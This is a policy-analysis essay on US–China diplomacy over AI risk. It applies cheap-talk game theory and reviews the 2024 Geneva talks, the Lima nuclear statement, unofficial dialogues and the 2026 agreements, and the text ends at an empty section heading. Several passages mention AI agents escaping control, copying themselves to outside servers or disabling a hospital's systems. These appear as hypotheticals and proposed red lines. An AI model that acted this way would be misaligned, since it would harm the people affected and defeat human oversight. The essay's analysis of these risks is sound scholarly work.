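Agreements can be easier to keep when the parties deal with each other repeatedly. Farrell and Rabin discuss two competing firms that agree to restrict output, each threatening to return to full production if the other cheats. Two governments could likewise threaten to resume racing, but the threat would deter only a government that expected to be caught cheating before the race was decided, so it would still depend on verification.

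### Aumann's objection and the replies to it

The game theorist Robert Aumann raised a serious objection to the idea that diplomacy helps in a stag hunt in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). In the game above, a country that intends to race gets 3 if the other holds back and 2 if the other races too. It therefore wants the other to hold back, and it will promise restraint just as an honest country would. The promise is self-committing but not self-signalling, so the listener should learn nothing from it.

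Farrell and Rabin accept the logic but suspect that talk would help anyway. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this on students in Barcelona, who played with strangers for small sums. One player in each pair wrote down an intended move, and then both moved. In the stag hunts, one of which has the same two-thirds threshold as the game above, pairs reached the best joint outcome 86 per cent of the time, against 16 per cent when nobody could send a message. In a prisoner's dilemma, 79 per cent of senders announced that they would cooperate, but about one in ten of those did.

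Whether senders chose their move before or after writing the message mattered a good deal. When they had to choose first, pairs reached the good outcome only 38 per cent of the time. Two of the six groups almost always cooperated, and two soon stopped cooperating almost entirely.

Clark, Kay and Sefton got results closer to Aumann's prediction in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (1997). In their Manchester experiment, both players announced their intentions at the same time. Talk raised the rate of good outcomes only from 5.5 to 18.5 per cent, and even when both players had promised to cooperate, they did so less than half the time. In a similar game that gave players no reason to mislead each other, talk raised the rate from 2 to 70 per cent. Charness later used the Manchester payoffs with only one player speaking and got 84 per cent, so the difference may come from whether one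 player speaks or both do, or perhaps from differences between the students.

Diplomacy looks more like the discouraging versions of the experiments, because both governments speak and they have often settled their plans before the meeting. Students playing for a few pesetas are also a poor guide to how states behave. The experiments show that a self-serving promise can be informative, but not how informative a promise about AI would be.

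Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, give a theoretical reply. In their model almost every government would prefer that nobody armed, a few would arm whatever happened, and neither side knows which kind it faces. Suspicion can then spread. Suppose 5 per cent of governments would race regardless, and another 10 per cent are nervous enough to race if they see a 5 per cent chance that the rival will. That makes 15 per cent, which is enough to frighten another 20 per cent, and the total reaches 35. A government with the stag hunt payoffs above races once that chance passes one-third, so now it races too. (These percentages are invented, but Baliga and Sjöström prove that a race can become certain even when committed racers are very rare.)

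Talk can stop the chain by letting nervous governments, which mainly want to match whatever the rival does, announce that they are arming. The announcement makes the rival more likely to arm, but the rival no longer has to guess. Peaceful governments and committed racers both promise restraint. Because committed racers are rare, such a promise nearly always comes from a peaceful government, and the chance of an arms race can fall from certainty to almost zero.

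The result holds only if leaders who would race whatever happens are rare, so it shouldn't reassure anyone who thinks the leadership in Beijing or Washington is quite likely to do so. Baliga and Sjöström also say that their argument fails in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Which game AI resembles

Sceptics of the talks generally describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing while the other holds back. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes an extreme statement of this view, Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI will become "the ruler of the world". People who mainly fear losing control of AI, such as those who drafted the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty, describe something closer to a stag hunt, in which each side does best if both hold back, because whoever built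 the AI would be in danger too.

With the payoffs above, the two camps disagree about whether racing alone is worth more or less than 4. Suppose it is worth 5 if the AI stays under control and nothing if it doesn't. If the chance of losing control is 40 per cent, racing alone is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes the stag hunt in the table. The game changes once that chance exceeds 20 per cent, the point at which racing alone is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4. Two officials can therefore agree about each other's character and still disagree about the value of talks if one puts the chance of losing control at 10 per cent and the other at 30.

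Talks could therefore be useful by changing a government's estimate of the danger, and with it the game the government believes it is playing. But a warning from the leading country is suspect for the reason Aumann gave, since the leader gains if its rival slows down, whether or not the danger is real. The Global Times accused Amodei of this kind of self-interested warning. An experiment that Chinese researchers can repeat in their own laboratory would avoid the problem, because they could check the result themselves.

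### A warning that needs no inspectors

Incident warnings are a separate matter, and here the case for talks is much stronger. Return to the hospital whose computers fail because of an AI agent from a rival country. Suppose that without a warning there is a 30 per cent chance that the hospital's government mistakes the accident for an attack. With a warning, the chance is 10 per cent. If the misreading would cost the agent's home government 100, in whatever units it uses to compare such things, the warning is worth

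(0.3 − 0.1) × 100 = 20.

The home government should warn if disclosure would harm it by less than 20 through embarrassment, lawsuits and exposed weaknesses. These numbers are illustrative too. This conclusion doesn't require verifying anything about training, and it holds even if the two governments are in a prisoner's dilemma over training.

A government that had attacked on purpose would also call it an accident, but timing helps to tell the two cases apart. An attacker has little reason to tell the victim which machines to disconnect before the damage is done, so a prompt and specific warning is close to self-signalling, unlike an explanation that arrives after investigators have traced the agent. If a late explanation reduced the chance of misreading only to 25 per cent, it would be worth 5, and a government that faced a disclosure cost of 10 would keep quiet.

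### What talks can do without verification

The clearest sign that a warning channel works is that a government learned of a problem through it before finding the problem itself, or changed its response because of an answer it received. The number of messages exchanged is only weak evidence that the channel works.

Talks can also produce shared terms. Much as in the restaurant problem, both sides gain from using the same word for the same thing. If an American report uses "loss of control" to mean that an agent copied itself to an outside server, and a Chinese reader takes it to mean that a chatbot gave a wrong answer, the report is useless. Governments may still argue over whose term to use, as they did over "super intelligence", and Farrell and Rabin warn that such disputes can use up much of the gain from agreeing. Talks have succeeded in producing shared terms when both governments put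 the same definition into their own rules or reporting forms, which is much harder than printing it in a joint statement.

In talks, officials can learn what the other side fears and how its institutions work. A Chinese official may not know whether the White House can order an American company to shut down a model, and an American official may not know which Chinese ministry would hear first about an escaped AI agent. They may also misjudge each other's motives. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that one side's reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other. Diplomacy can reduce that danger, though the paper cautions that it cannot remove it entirely. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that even an adversary's cheap talk can change how a state sees its intentions. A state that feels threatened may build arms or find new allies instead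 of backing down or fighting, so governments have a reason not to sound hostile unnecessarily. To tell whether officials have learned anything, one could ask them before and after the talks to predict how the other government would react to a particular event, which would give better evidence than friendlier language in a readout.

Laboratories can share safety practices, such as how one of them isolates agents during a test, without making any commitments. In the race model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, danger increases as the eventual loser's carelessness contributes more to the overall risk, so the leading country has a selfish reason to care about safety in the trailing one. But a method for controlling an AI model may also make the model more useful, so sharing the method could speed up the rival.

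*The IAEA Solution* analyses a more ambitious exchange, in which the trailing country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This bargain can sometimes be self-enforcing. But when the rewards of being first are high, it prevents a race only for certain sizes of gap between the two countries. *Safety Not Guaranteed* adds that when the rivals are only moderately hostile, the trailing country does not use a risky technology until it has caught up. Evidence that an ordinary exchange of safety practices worked would be a laboratory that changed a procedure because of what it heard, and an accident that was then not repeated elsewhere.

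Preparing verification takes longer. The governments have to settle definitions and inspectors' rights, and engineers have to try to defeat each other's devices. This work doesn't commit either government to a limit, but it shortens the delay if they later want one. Success would mean a device that both sides had tested, or at least an agreed list of the technical questions still open. If several years of meetings produced neither, there would be reason to doubt that the two sides were preparing for verification.

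Talks can strengthen cautious officials at home. A scheduled meeting gives a ministry a deadline for settling its position. An official who wants companies to report accidents can tell colleagues that the other country is considering the same rule, which weakens the argument that the rule would only help the rival. Evidence of this effect would be a domestic rule or budget that followed the talks and that officials defended by citing them. The cause would still be hard to establish, because governments also adopt safety rules after accidents and elections.

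Finally, regular meetings can help officials stay in contact during a dispute. Officials who have met before can tell an unusual message from a routine one. But cancelling a meeting is among the easiest ways to show anger, so a channel is most at risk when the two sides need it most. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Even many meetings in calm periods don't show whether a channel will survive a dispute.

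### How talks can do harm

The most direct harm is false reassurance. In the earlier stag hunt, if the other country has only a 50 per cent chance of holding back, racing is worth 2.5 points on average and holding back is worth 2. If a friendly summit persuades a government that the chance is 80 per cent, it holds back and loses half a point on average. If the real chance is 20 per cent, it loses 1.4 points on average.

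Baliga and Sjöström cite the naval accord of 1935, which limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one. British leaders knew they could not easily assess Hitler's strength, but thought trusting him was worth the risk. Hitler, however, was signing treaties he did not intend to respect. The Soviet Union likewise expanded its germ weapons programme after signing the 1972 convention that banned such weapons. Baliga and Sjöström think both sides may have been sincere when they signed the test ban treaty of 1963, so their examples do not settle whether to believe a dovish message.

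Talks can also take the place of stronger measures. When AI accidents alarm the public, a government can hold a summit to show that it is acting. This is much easier than passing a law on reporting accidents, and it annoys fewer companies. The harm is hard to prove, because the law might not have passed even without the talks. The best evidence would be a measure that officials had drafted and then postponed, giving the talks as their reason.

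A good record of compliance doesn't show that an agreement changed what states did. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue that states mostly keep their treaties without much enforcement because the treaties often require little more than the states would have done anyway. They were answering scholars who had concluded from the same record that enforcement matters little. If a country plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and promises to stay below 5 × 10²⁶, it will comply perfectly without changing its plans. To judge an agreement, we have to compare what a country did with what it would otherwise have done, and that usually involves guesswork.

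A government that badly wants the talks to continue may start making concessions to keep them going. The other side can put off the next meeting until it gets something, such as a delayed sanction or a licence to buy chips. In 2024 the Chinese delegation turned the conversation to export controls, so China would probably seek concessions on those. A government might sensibly trade chips for a limit that it could verify, but it does harm when it gives up something concrete and gets only another meeting. An outsider can look for this by listing what each side gave and received in the same months.

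Any useful conversation also gives away information. An incident report shared in talks may show how capable a model was, which defences it defeated and how long its owner took to notice. Other countries' intelligence services would want this information, and they can help write their delegations' questions.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. This counts against the obvious defence of openness, that rivals who understand each other are less likely to panic. In the paper's model, each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and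 a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them.

If both capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by Δ, it chooses a safety of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. A leader who sees a rival close behind therefore drops most of its precautions. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
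|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Because governments know something about their own laboratories, the last two columns are more useful to a diplomat than the column of zeros. Comparing them shows that learning about the rival makes disaster more likely when enmity is high. In the bottom row, where enmity is lower and cutting corners matters more to the result, the same knowledge makes disaster less likely. Lower enmity always reduces the risk in this model, so talks that revealed capabilities but also reduced hostility could still leave everyone safer.

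Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the model and get a result more favourable to openness. They find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge, except when a small lead almost decides the race. Rivals compete less when they discover that they are far apart, but may cut safety drastically if they discover that they are close. Since American and Chinese developers may be only about half a year apart, delegates have some reason to share safety methods freely and to be more careful with details of their best unreleased models.

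### How overpromising works

Overpromising means describing the result of talks as stronger than the text supports or anyone can verify. This can happen without anyone lying, because negotiators often reach agreement by choosing a phrase that each side can read in its own way. Each government then publishes its own reading, and headlines shorten it. A sentence saying that two countries will discuss the risks of AI may end up reported as an agreement to control those risks.

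A leader gets the credit on the day of the summit, but a breach may take years to emerge and may embarrass a successor. The other government has little reason to correct an exaggerated account of the talks that makes both leaders look good. Officials who know better may keep quiet because they want the next meeting to happen.

When talks disappoint, people may stop believing the modest claims as well as the grand ones. American officials accused China in 2018 of breaking its 2015 promise on commercial hacking, and critics of later talks could point to that. Farrell and Rabin describe a "babbling" equilibrium, in which listeners ignore every message, so speakers have no reason to make theirs meaningful. They consider it absurd between people who share a language and want to be understood, but it seems more plausible between governments that have misled each other before.

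Past disappointments can damage even an incident channel. In the hospital example, a trusted warning was worth 20. If the neighbour had grown cynical and the same warning reduced the chance of misreading only from 30 to 25 per cent, it would be worth 5. A government that stood to lose 10 by disclosing the incident would then stay silent, though it would have warned a neighbour that trusted it. An exaggerated claim about limits on training can therefore make a government less likely to report an escaped agent, even though neither the claim nor the report involves inspectors.

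### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to the AI talks and to the older cases.

1. What did the parties promise? The answer has to come from the text, or from the points on which both readouts agree. It should also say whether the promise asked for more than the parties would have done anyway.

2. What could each side check? A promise may be easy to check in one part and impossible in another, and the date on which a government could detect a breach matters as much as whether it could detect one at all.

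3. Which function did the talks serve, and did the channel survive a crisis? A channel that officials used during a quarrel has shown more than one that has only held meetings, and talks that produced no limit may still have delivered a warning or improved a laboratory's safety.

4. How did the public claims compare with the result? This means setting what leaders said on the day beside what the text allowed, and then beside what happened over the following years.

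## The US–China government meeting of 2024 and the unofficial talks around it

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. According to the White House readout (reproduced by the American Presidency Project), they "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" through such talks. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) confirmed that there would be talks. The Chinese government was less clear about their purpose. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) found its statement vaguer than the American one because it listed AI beside counter-narcotics as one of several subjects for cooperation. Neither government explained what form the talks would take, so a single meeting would fulfil the agreement.

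### Seven hours in Geneva

That meeting took place six months later, after American officials had tried to lower expectations. They told reporters that they wanted to exchange views on the technical risks of advanced AI, how each government handled those risks at home and the role of international governance. They did not want a joint statement. Their "technology protection policies", which include controls on advanced chip exports to China, were "not up for negotiation", according to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss ‘AI Risk’* (2024).

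On 14 May 2024, about nine officials each from the United States and China talked for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, The Japan Times (2024) reported. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, co-chaired the meeting, according to the ministry's readout, translated by Geopolitechs. The Chinese delegation also included officials from the ministries of science and industry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed its defence ministry among the participants.

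Both readouts called the discussion constructive and said the two sides had explained how they saw the risks of AI and what they were doing about them. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024) also said the United States had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) said China had objected to American "restrictions and repression" and wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. The meeting produced no decisions or joint text, as China-US Focus (2024) noted, and neither readout gave a date for another round.

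American analysts tend to blame the choice of delegates. According to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), Washington sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while Beijing sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) also describes a mismatch and recommends pairing senior officials with technical experts next time.

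The published lists support this only in part. Four of the Chinese bodies fund, plan or regulate AI, although little can be inferred about a delegate from the name of their ministry. The two sides also disagreed about the purpose of the meeting. The US had refused in advance to negotiate over its chip controls, the part of American AI policy that hurt China most. Better-matched delegations might have had a more technical conversation about runaway AI, but the dispute over chip controls would have remained.

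### Why no second round followed

Helen Toner, a Georgetown University analyst and former OpenAI board member, said at the time that "the real verdict" would be whether the talks continued, according to *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*. Geopolitechs took the friendly parts of the readouts as a sign that a second round was likely. But *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, September 2026) still described Geneva as the last official AI dialogue between the two countries, more than two years after it took place.

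Ryan Hass, who directs the China center at the Brookings Institution, blames poor preparation. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he calls the Biden administration's attempt "shambolic" and says the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the likely results. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the Los Angeles Times a different account. He believes Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, accepted the need for cooperation but felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process. After the 2024 election, Sullivan advised Donald Trump's team to take up the dialogue, but they "didn't seem particularly interested in it".

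Biden stayed in office for eight months after the Geneva meeting, so Trump's lack of interest can't explain why nothing happened in that time. It could explain most of the following sixteen months, until Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart the talks.

For the first eight months, Chinese reluctance looks like a better explanation than poor preparation, because Beijing was also avoiding talks on nuclear arms control. *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024) reports that Beijing had declined to schedule a second meeting after one in November 2023 and had not given a "substantive response" to three American proposals for reducing nuclear risks. Export controls probably added to the reluctance. Singer writes that a deal exchanging chips for safety commitments was rejected in 2024, which left Beijing with less to gain from another meeting.

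This evidence comes mostly from Americans, and Sullivan has his own record to defend. A Chinese official could reply that Washington was asking for help with safety while trying to hold back China's AI industry, and China more or less made that complaint in its official summary of the Geneva meeting.

### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

Official diplomacy on AI continued after the Geneva talks. On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to Sullivan (2026) in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, this sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Negotiations must therefore have begun around the time of the Woodside summit or earlier, and they continued after Geneva without a second round of the AI dialogue.

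For the United States, the sentence repeated existing policy. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security pointed out in May 2024 that Washington had pledged in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for nuclear weapons use, while China's military had not (Keaten, *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*, 2024). A White House memorandum of October 2024 also prohibited using AI to get around the existing launch procedures (GZERO Media, *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, 2024). China's public position did change in Lima. It is unknown whether anything changed in its nuclear forces, and there is no public evidence that Beijing had planned to let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

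The commitment is extremely hard to verify. To confirm that a human makes the decision to use nuclear weapons, an inspector would need access to the nuclear command system, which both countries guard more closely than almost anything else. A breach might go undetected until a missile was in flight.

The text also covers only the decision to use a weapon, not software that interprets radar signals or recommends targets. If an AI system wrongly reported that missiles were approaching and a president ordered a launch, a human would still have made the decision.

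Some public accounts made the promise sound broader than it was. The Los Angeles Times described it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which would include warning systems and communications. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps fund unofficial US–China talks on AI, told a Brookings audience in January 2025 that the presidents were going to put a safe, human system in place, though their promise did not provide for any system.

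Sullivan argues that even this sentence was hard to get. Chinese officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar wording in multilateral bodies, so an agreement with Washington would expose a difference between Beijing and Moscow. If he is right, agreeing did China some small diplomatic harm, which makes the statement more informative than one that had no consequences for China. The statement also gave later negotiators something to extend. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University has suggested bringing in other nuclear powers, according to AI Safety in China, and the two governments' later understanding on human involvement in major military operations covers more than nuclear weapons.

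MacCarthy and Schonander approve of the statement, but their account of it supports the case against it. They write that each country would have kept humans in control whatever the other did, and that the governments negotiated the timing and context of the announcement rather than "the adherence to the policy". Scharre had already called human control of nuclear weapons "a low bar". Few leaders want to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war, so the doubt that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom raised about easy promises applies here.

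A leader might still be tempted to automate nuclear retaliation if a surprise attack could kill everyone with authority to order it. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this situation, although by most accounts it left the last step to officers in a bunker. The Lima promise would matter most to a government considering a fully automatic version, and a rival would have almost no chance of discovering such a system.

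The case for calling the sentence a useful first norm therefore depends on what it made possible later. The sentence showed that the two governments could finish a negotiation about AI. But they took over a year to agree on something neither opposed, which is a discouraging pace for subjects on which they disagree.

### What the scientists asked for

Scientists began their own meetings shortly before Woodside. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety in October 2023 at Ditchley Park in England. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, as has Geoffrey Hinton, who signed later statements. The group met again in Beijing in March 2024, in Venice that September and in Shanghai in July 2025.

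The Ditchley statement asked governments to register powerful models, monitor large data centres and track AI incidents. It asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing, the scientists proposed red lines for AI systems. A system should not, for example, copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, carry out a seriously damaging cyberattack on its own, or help someone design weapons of mass destruction. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed the Beijing statement, as did Xue Lan, the Tsinghua professor who later moderated the Hong Kong forum on slowing AI.

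The Venice statement proposed an international body to connect national AI safety authorities, and funds for independent research into ways to verify developers' claims. The Shanghai statement called on governments to agree on red lines that others could verify, and on developers to show that a powerful system was safe before deploying it.

It is hard to show that any government acted because of these statements. The executive order that Biden signed on 30 October 2023 made companies report their largest training runs, much as the Ditchley scientists wanted. But the White House had been drafting it for months, and the scientists published their statement only that week. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. No major government has made the request for a third of research budgets a requirement.

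There are signs that China's leaders were interested in AI safety, but not that the unofficial talks caused that interest. A Communist Party plenum called in July 2024 for a system to oversee AI safety, and Xi had written a personal letter to Yao the month before. The letter marked Yao's twenty years of teaching and research in China, so it shows that one of the scientists had Xi's attention, but not that Xi had read about the red lines.

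Singer points to a change in Chinese research. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results resembled his company's. By contrast, the Chinese delegation at the Geneva meeting treated runaway AI as an academic worry. But the researchers could have learned about the risks from published papers or from working with more capable models. Gao Wen's later proposal about systems that could rewrite their own goals is also close to the red lines from Beijing, but it is not yet a rule.

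### What former officials and security experts discussed

The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua concentrates on military uses of AI. Fu Ying and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, led the first rounds from October 2019, according to the South China Morning Post. Colin Kahl, formerly the Pentagon's senior policy official under Biden, later headed the American side. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation have paid for the talks, which have been held in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

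Several participants explained their methods in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). For the first few years they published nothing, so that people could speak without preparing for an audience. Each side sent memos in advance, including one on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thought these memos were among its most useful products. They made it harder for Americans to believe that Chinese engineers didn't understand the failures. Americans who believed that might assume that China would rush its systems into use, and feel pressure to cut corners themselves.

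Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote scenarios about accidents so that readers could not tell which country had caused them. Later the experts played war games in mixed teams. They also published a glossary of AI terms in August 2024. Dong Ting of Tsinghua said they discussed "meaningful human control" partly to find out why the two sides understood it differently, whether or not they could agree on a definition. The experts were encouraged that the five recognised nuclear powers had published a joint nuclear glossary in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussion.

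A separate group met in Thailand in the same week as the Geneva talks. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) interviewed two of its American members, including Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's AI center. In one exercise, a weapon from "Green-Land" kills a pilot from "Blue-Land" because of an algorithm's mistake. The players realised that nobody would believe its explanation unless Green-Land had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and transparency.

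So the group began drafting standards for investigating such accidents, under which a country would keep a faulty weapon out of service until it fixed the cause. An investigation under rules both sides had already accepted would be harder to dismiss than a phone call claiming an accident.

### Whether unofficial talks kept a channel open

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had held 11 rounds by January 2025 and 14 by June 2026, according to Brookings and the Center for International Security and Strategy. The experts met about twice a year both before and after January 2025, so they roughly kept their pace while the official AI dialogue was dormant. They had also continued to meet through the pandemic and two changes of president. This suggests that unofficial talks can continue when official ones stop.

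Talks among experts can do much less about an AI incident than an official channel between governments could. If an AI agent from China were found in an American hospital network, a Tsinghua professor could not say on Beijing's behalf whose it was or order anyone to shut it down. The professor might know which official to ask, but that would be a slow way to get help. The participants' public accounts describe simulated accidents but give no example of a government using the dialogue to handle a real one.

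The quarrels that stop official talks also affect unofficial ones. Xiao Qian, who has taken part in the Tsinghua dialogue since it began, said at the Brookings event that new sanctions sometimes made it harder to hold the talks. She thinks the talks continued partly because both teams considered the subject too important to drop.

Alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model seems to have been the immediate reason the governments returned to AI in 2026. The experts' work may still have made the return easier, since both countries now had people who knew the subject and each other. Xiao described this as a purpose of the experts' dialogue, saying that scholars should prepare while governments were not ready. The evidence that the experts' work helped would be stronger if officials had adopted their shared vocabulary. But in September 2026, after years of work on definitions, the White House and the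 Chinese Foreign Ministry still used different names for the subject of their new dialogue.

### Access, candour and credit

Unofficial talks matter to governments only if someone tells them what happened. In the Thai dialogue this depended on friendships. One American described meeting former colleagues to "debrief over a beer" and hoping that the Chinese participants did something similar. The team also met Pentagon officials before the trip and planned to meet them again afterwards. Informal debriefs work well while the former colleagues are in office, but an American who had served under Biden would presumably have had fewer former colleagues in government after January 2025.

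David Edelman, a former White House official in the Brookings group, told Hass that unofficial talks let people explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". This makes it safer to suggest something new, but it also makes the suggestion easy to ignore, because a government doesn't have to explain dropping an idea it never endorsed.

Participants also have to be careful about what they say. Former American officials cannot reveal classified information, and Chinese scholars at state universities take a risk if they openly contradict the party. One American in the Thai group assumed that every meeting included someone whose job was to collect information on the Americans. He didn't mind, because he wanted his views to reach Beijing and thought an intelligence report would get them there faster.

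These limits make it hard to infer a government's views from a participant's opinion. Hass has noticed that his Chinese colleagues are more sceptical than the Americans about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses human thinking in all areas. Dong attributes this partly to a Chinese tradition that treats learning as endless, and partly to Chinese companies' focus on practical uses. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that China is uninterested in such AI, and told the Los Angeles Times that its leading laboratories complain about a shortage of compute. Dong may be describing her colleagues accurately even if Remler is right about the laboratories.

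Influence on leaders is even harder to trace, partly because several people claim credit for the same successes. An anonymous member of the Thai dialogue thinks that unofficial talks made officials comfortable with AI, and that without them it would probably not have been on the leaders' agenda at Woodside. Sullivan told PBS that he and his Chinese counterpart had prepared the proposal for the two presidents. Both accounts could be true, though each source has reason to emphasize their own role.

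Kahl similarly connected the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue to the Lima statement. The experts had agreed that humans should control nuclear launch decisions, and he was proud that the presidents then endorsed the principle. But the American position dated from 2022, and Sullivan's negotiations were under way by late 2023. Others were also proposing the principle in public. A week after the Geneva meeting, RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) suggested it as a subject for future talks.

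If the dialogue made a difference, it was probably by influencing the Chinese government, whose position had to change. The most convincing evidence would come from a Chinese official who could say when and why it changed. Sullivan, who negotiated with that government, calls unofficial talks valuable but writes that "there is no substitute for direct government-to-government engagement".

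## The US–China dialogue of 2026

The American and Chinese governments returned to the subject of AI in May 2026, two years after their delegations had left Geneva without a date for another meeting. Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May was the first by an American president in nine years (Fudan University, 2026). On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). He did not say when it would take place or who would lead it.

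The Fudan commentary welcomed the summit for bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework". But DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a Stanford forum of specialists, called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

### The first exchange, inside the trade talks

The first session took place four months later. Guancha's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026) reports a statement that Bessent gave the news site Axios a few days before the session. He said he wanted to discuss how to avoid common risks and how to keep the two countries' systems from splitting apart. He also expected to discuss both closed models and open-weight ones, whose developers publish the trained weights so that anyone with enough chips can run them.

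Bessent and He Lifeng met on Sunday 20 September at the New York headquarters of JPMorgan Chase. The meeting was planned to last a few hours and cover AI, trade, rare earths and other economic questions, whereas the Geneva delegations had spent seven hours on AI alone. Afterwards Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), had one sentence on AI and did not mention a mechanism.

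On 24 September China's Commerce Ministry called the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That description excluded the earlier Geneva meeting because diplomats had run it, while trade negotiators ran this one.

### Two texts, seven hours apart

Trump and Xi then met in Washington. The White House posted *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) just before midnight on 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) a little under seven hours later. The American wording below follows the reprint in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

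| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | "super intelligence" (SI) | "AI" |
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits" | The same words |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel" | Agree "to establish a bilateral communication channel" |

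The two governments' sentences are so similar that officials probably negotiated the wording together and let each side use its own name for the technology. The American text says the new name covers "the applicable emerging technologies" but doesn't list any, so an official notified of an "SI incident" might not know whether the term included ordinary chatbots.

The promises are small. The dialogue is only for exchanging views, and the channel has no deadline. Neither text defines an incident, names an office, requires anyone to send a warning or mentions the companies that run the models. The same negotiators could be precise when they wanted to be, since both documents give a figure for the planned tariff reductions, $30 billion of goods.

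The wording also changed during the week. Bessent had proposed a "notification" mechanism, which suggests an obligation to notify. In the agreed texts, the two governments promise a "communication channel", and they could keep that promise without ever using the channel. It isn't public whether Chinese negotiators objected to the stronger word or the Americans preferred a broader one.

The Chinese text adds, outside its numbered list, that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", but it does not connect the memorandum to the AI channel. If a software error made one country's drone fire on the other's ship, officers would presumably use the military line, but the engineers who could explain the error might work at a company that only the AI channel could reach.

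### The November session

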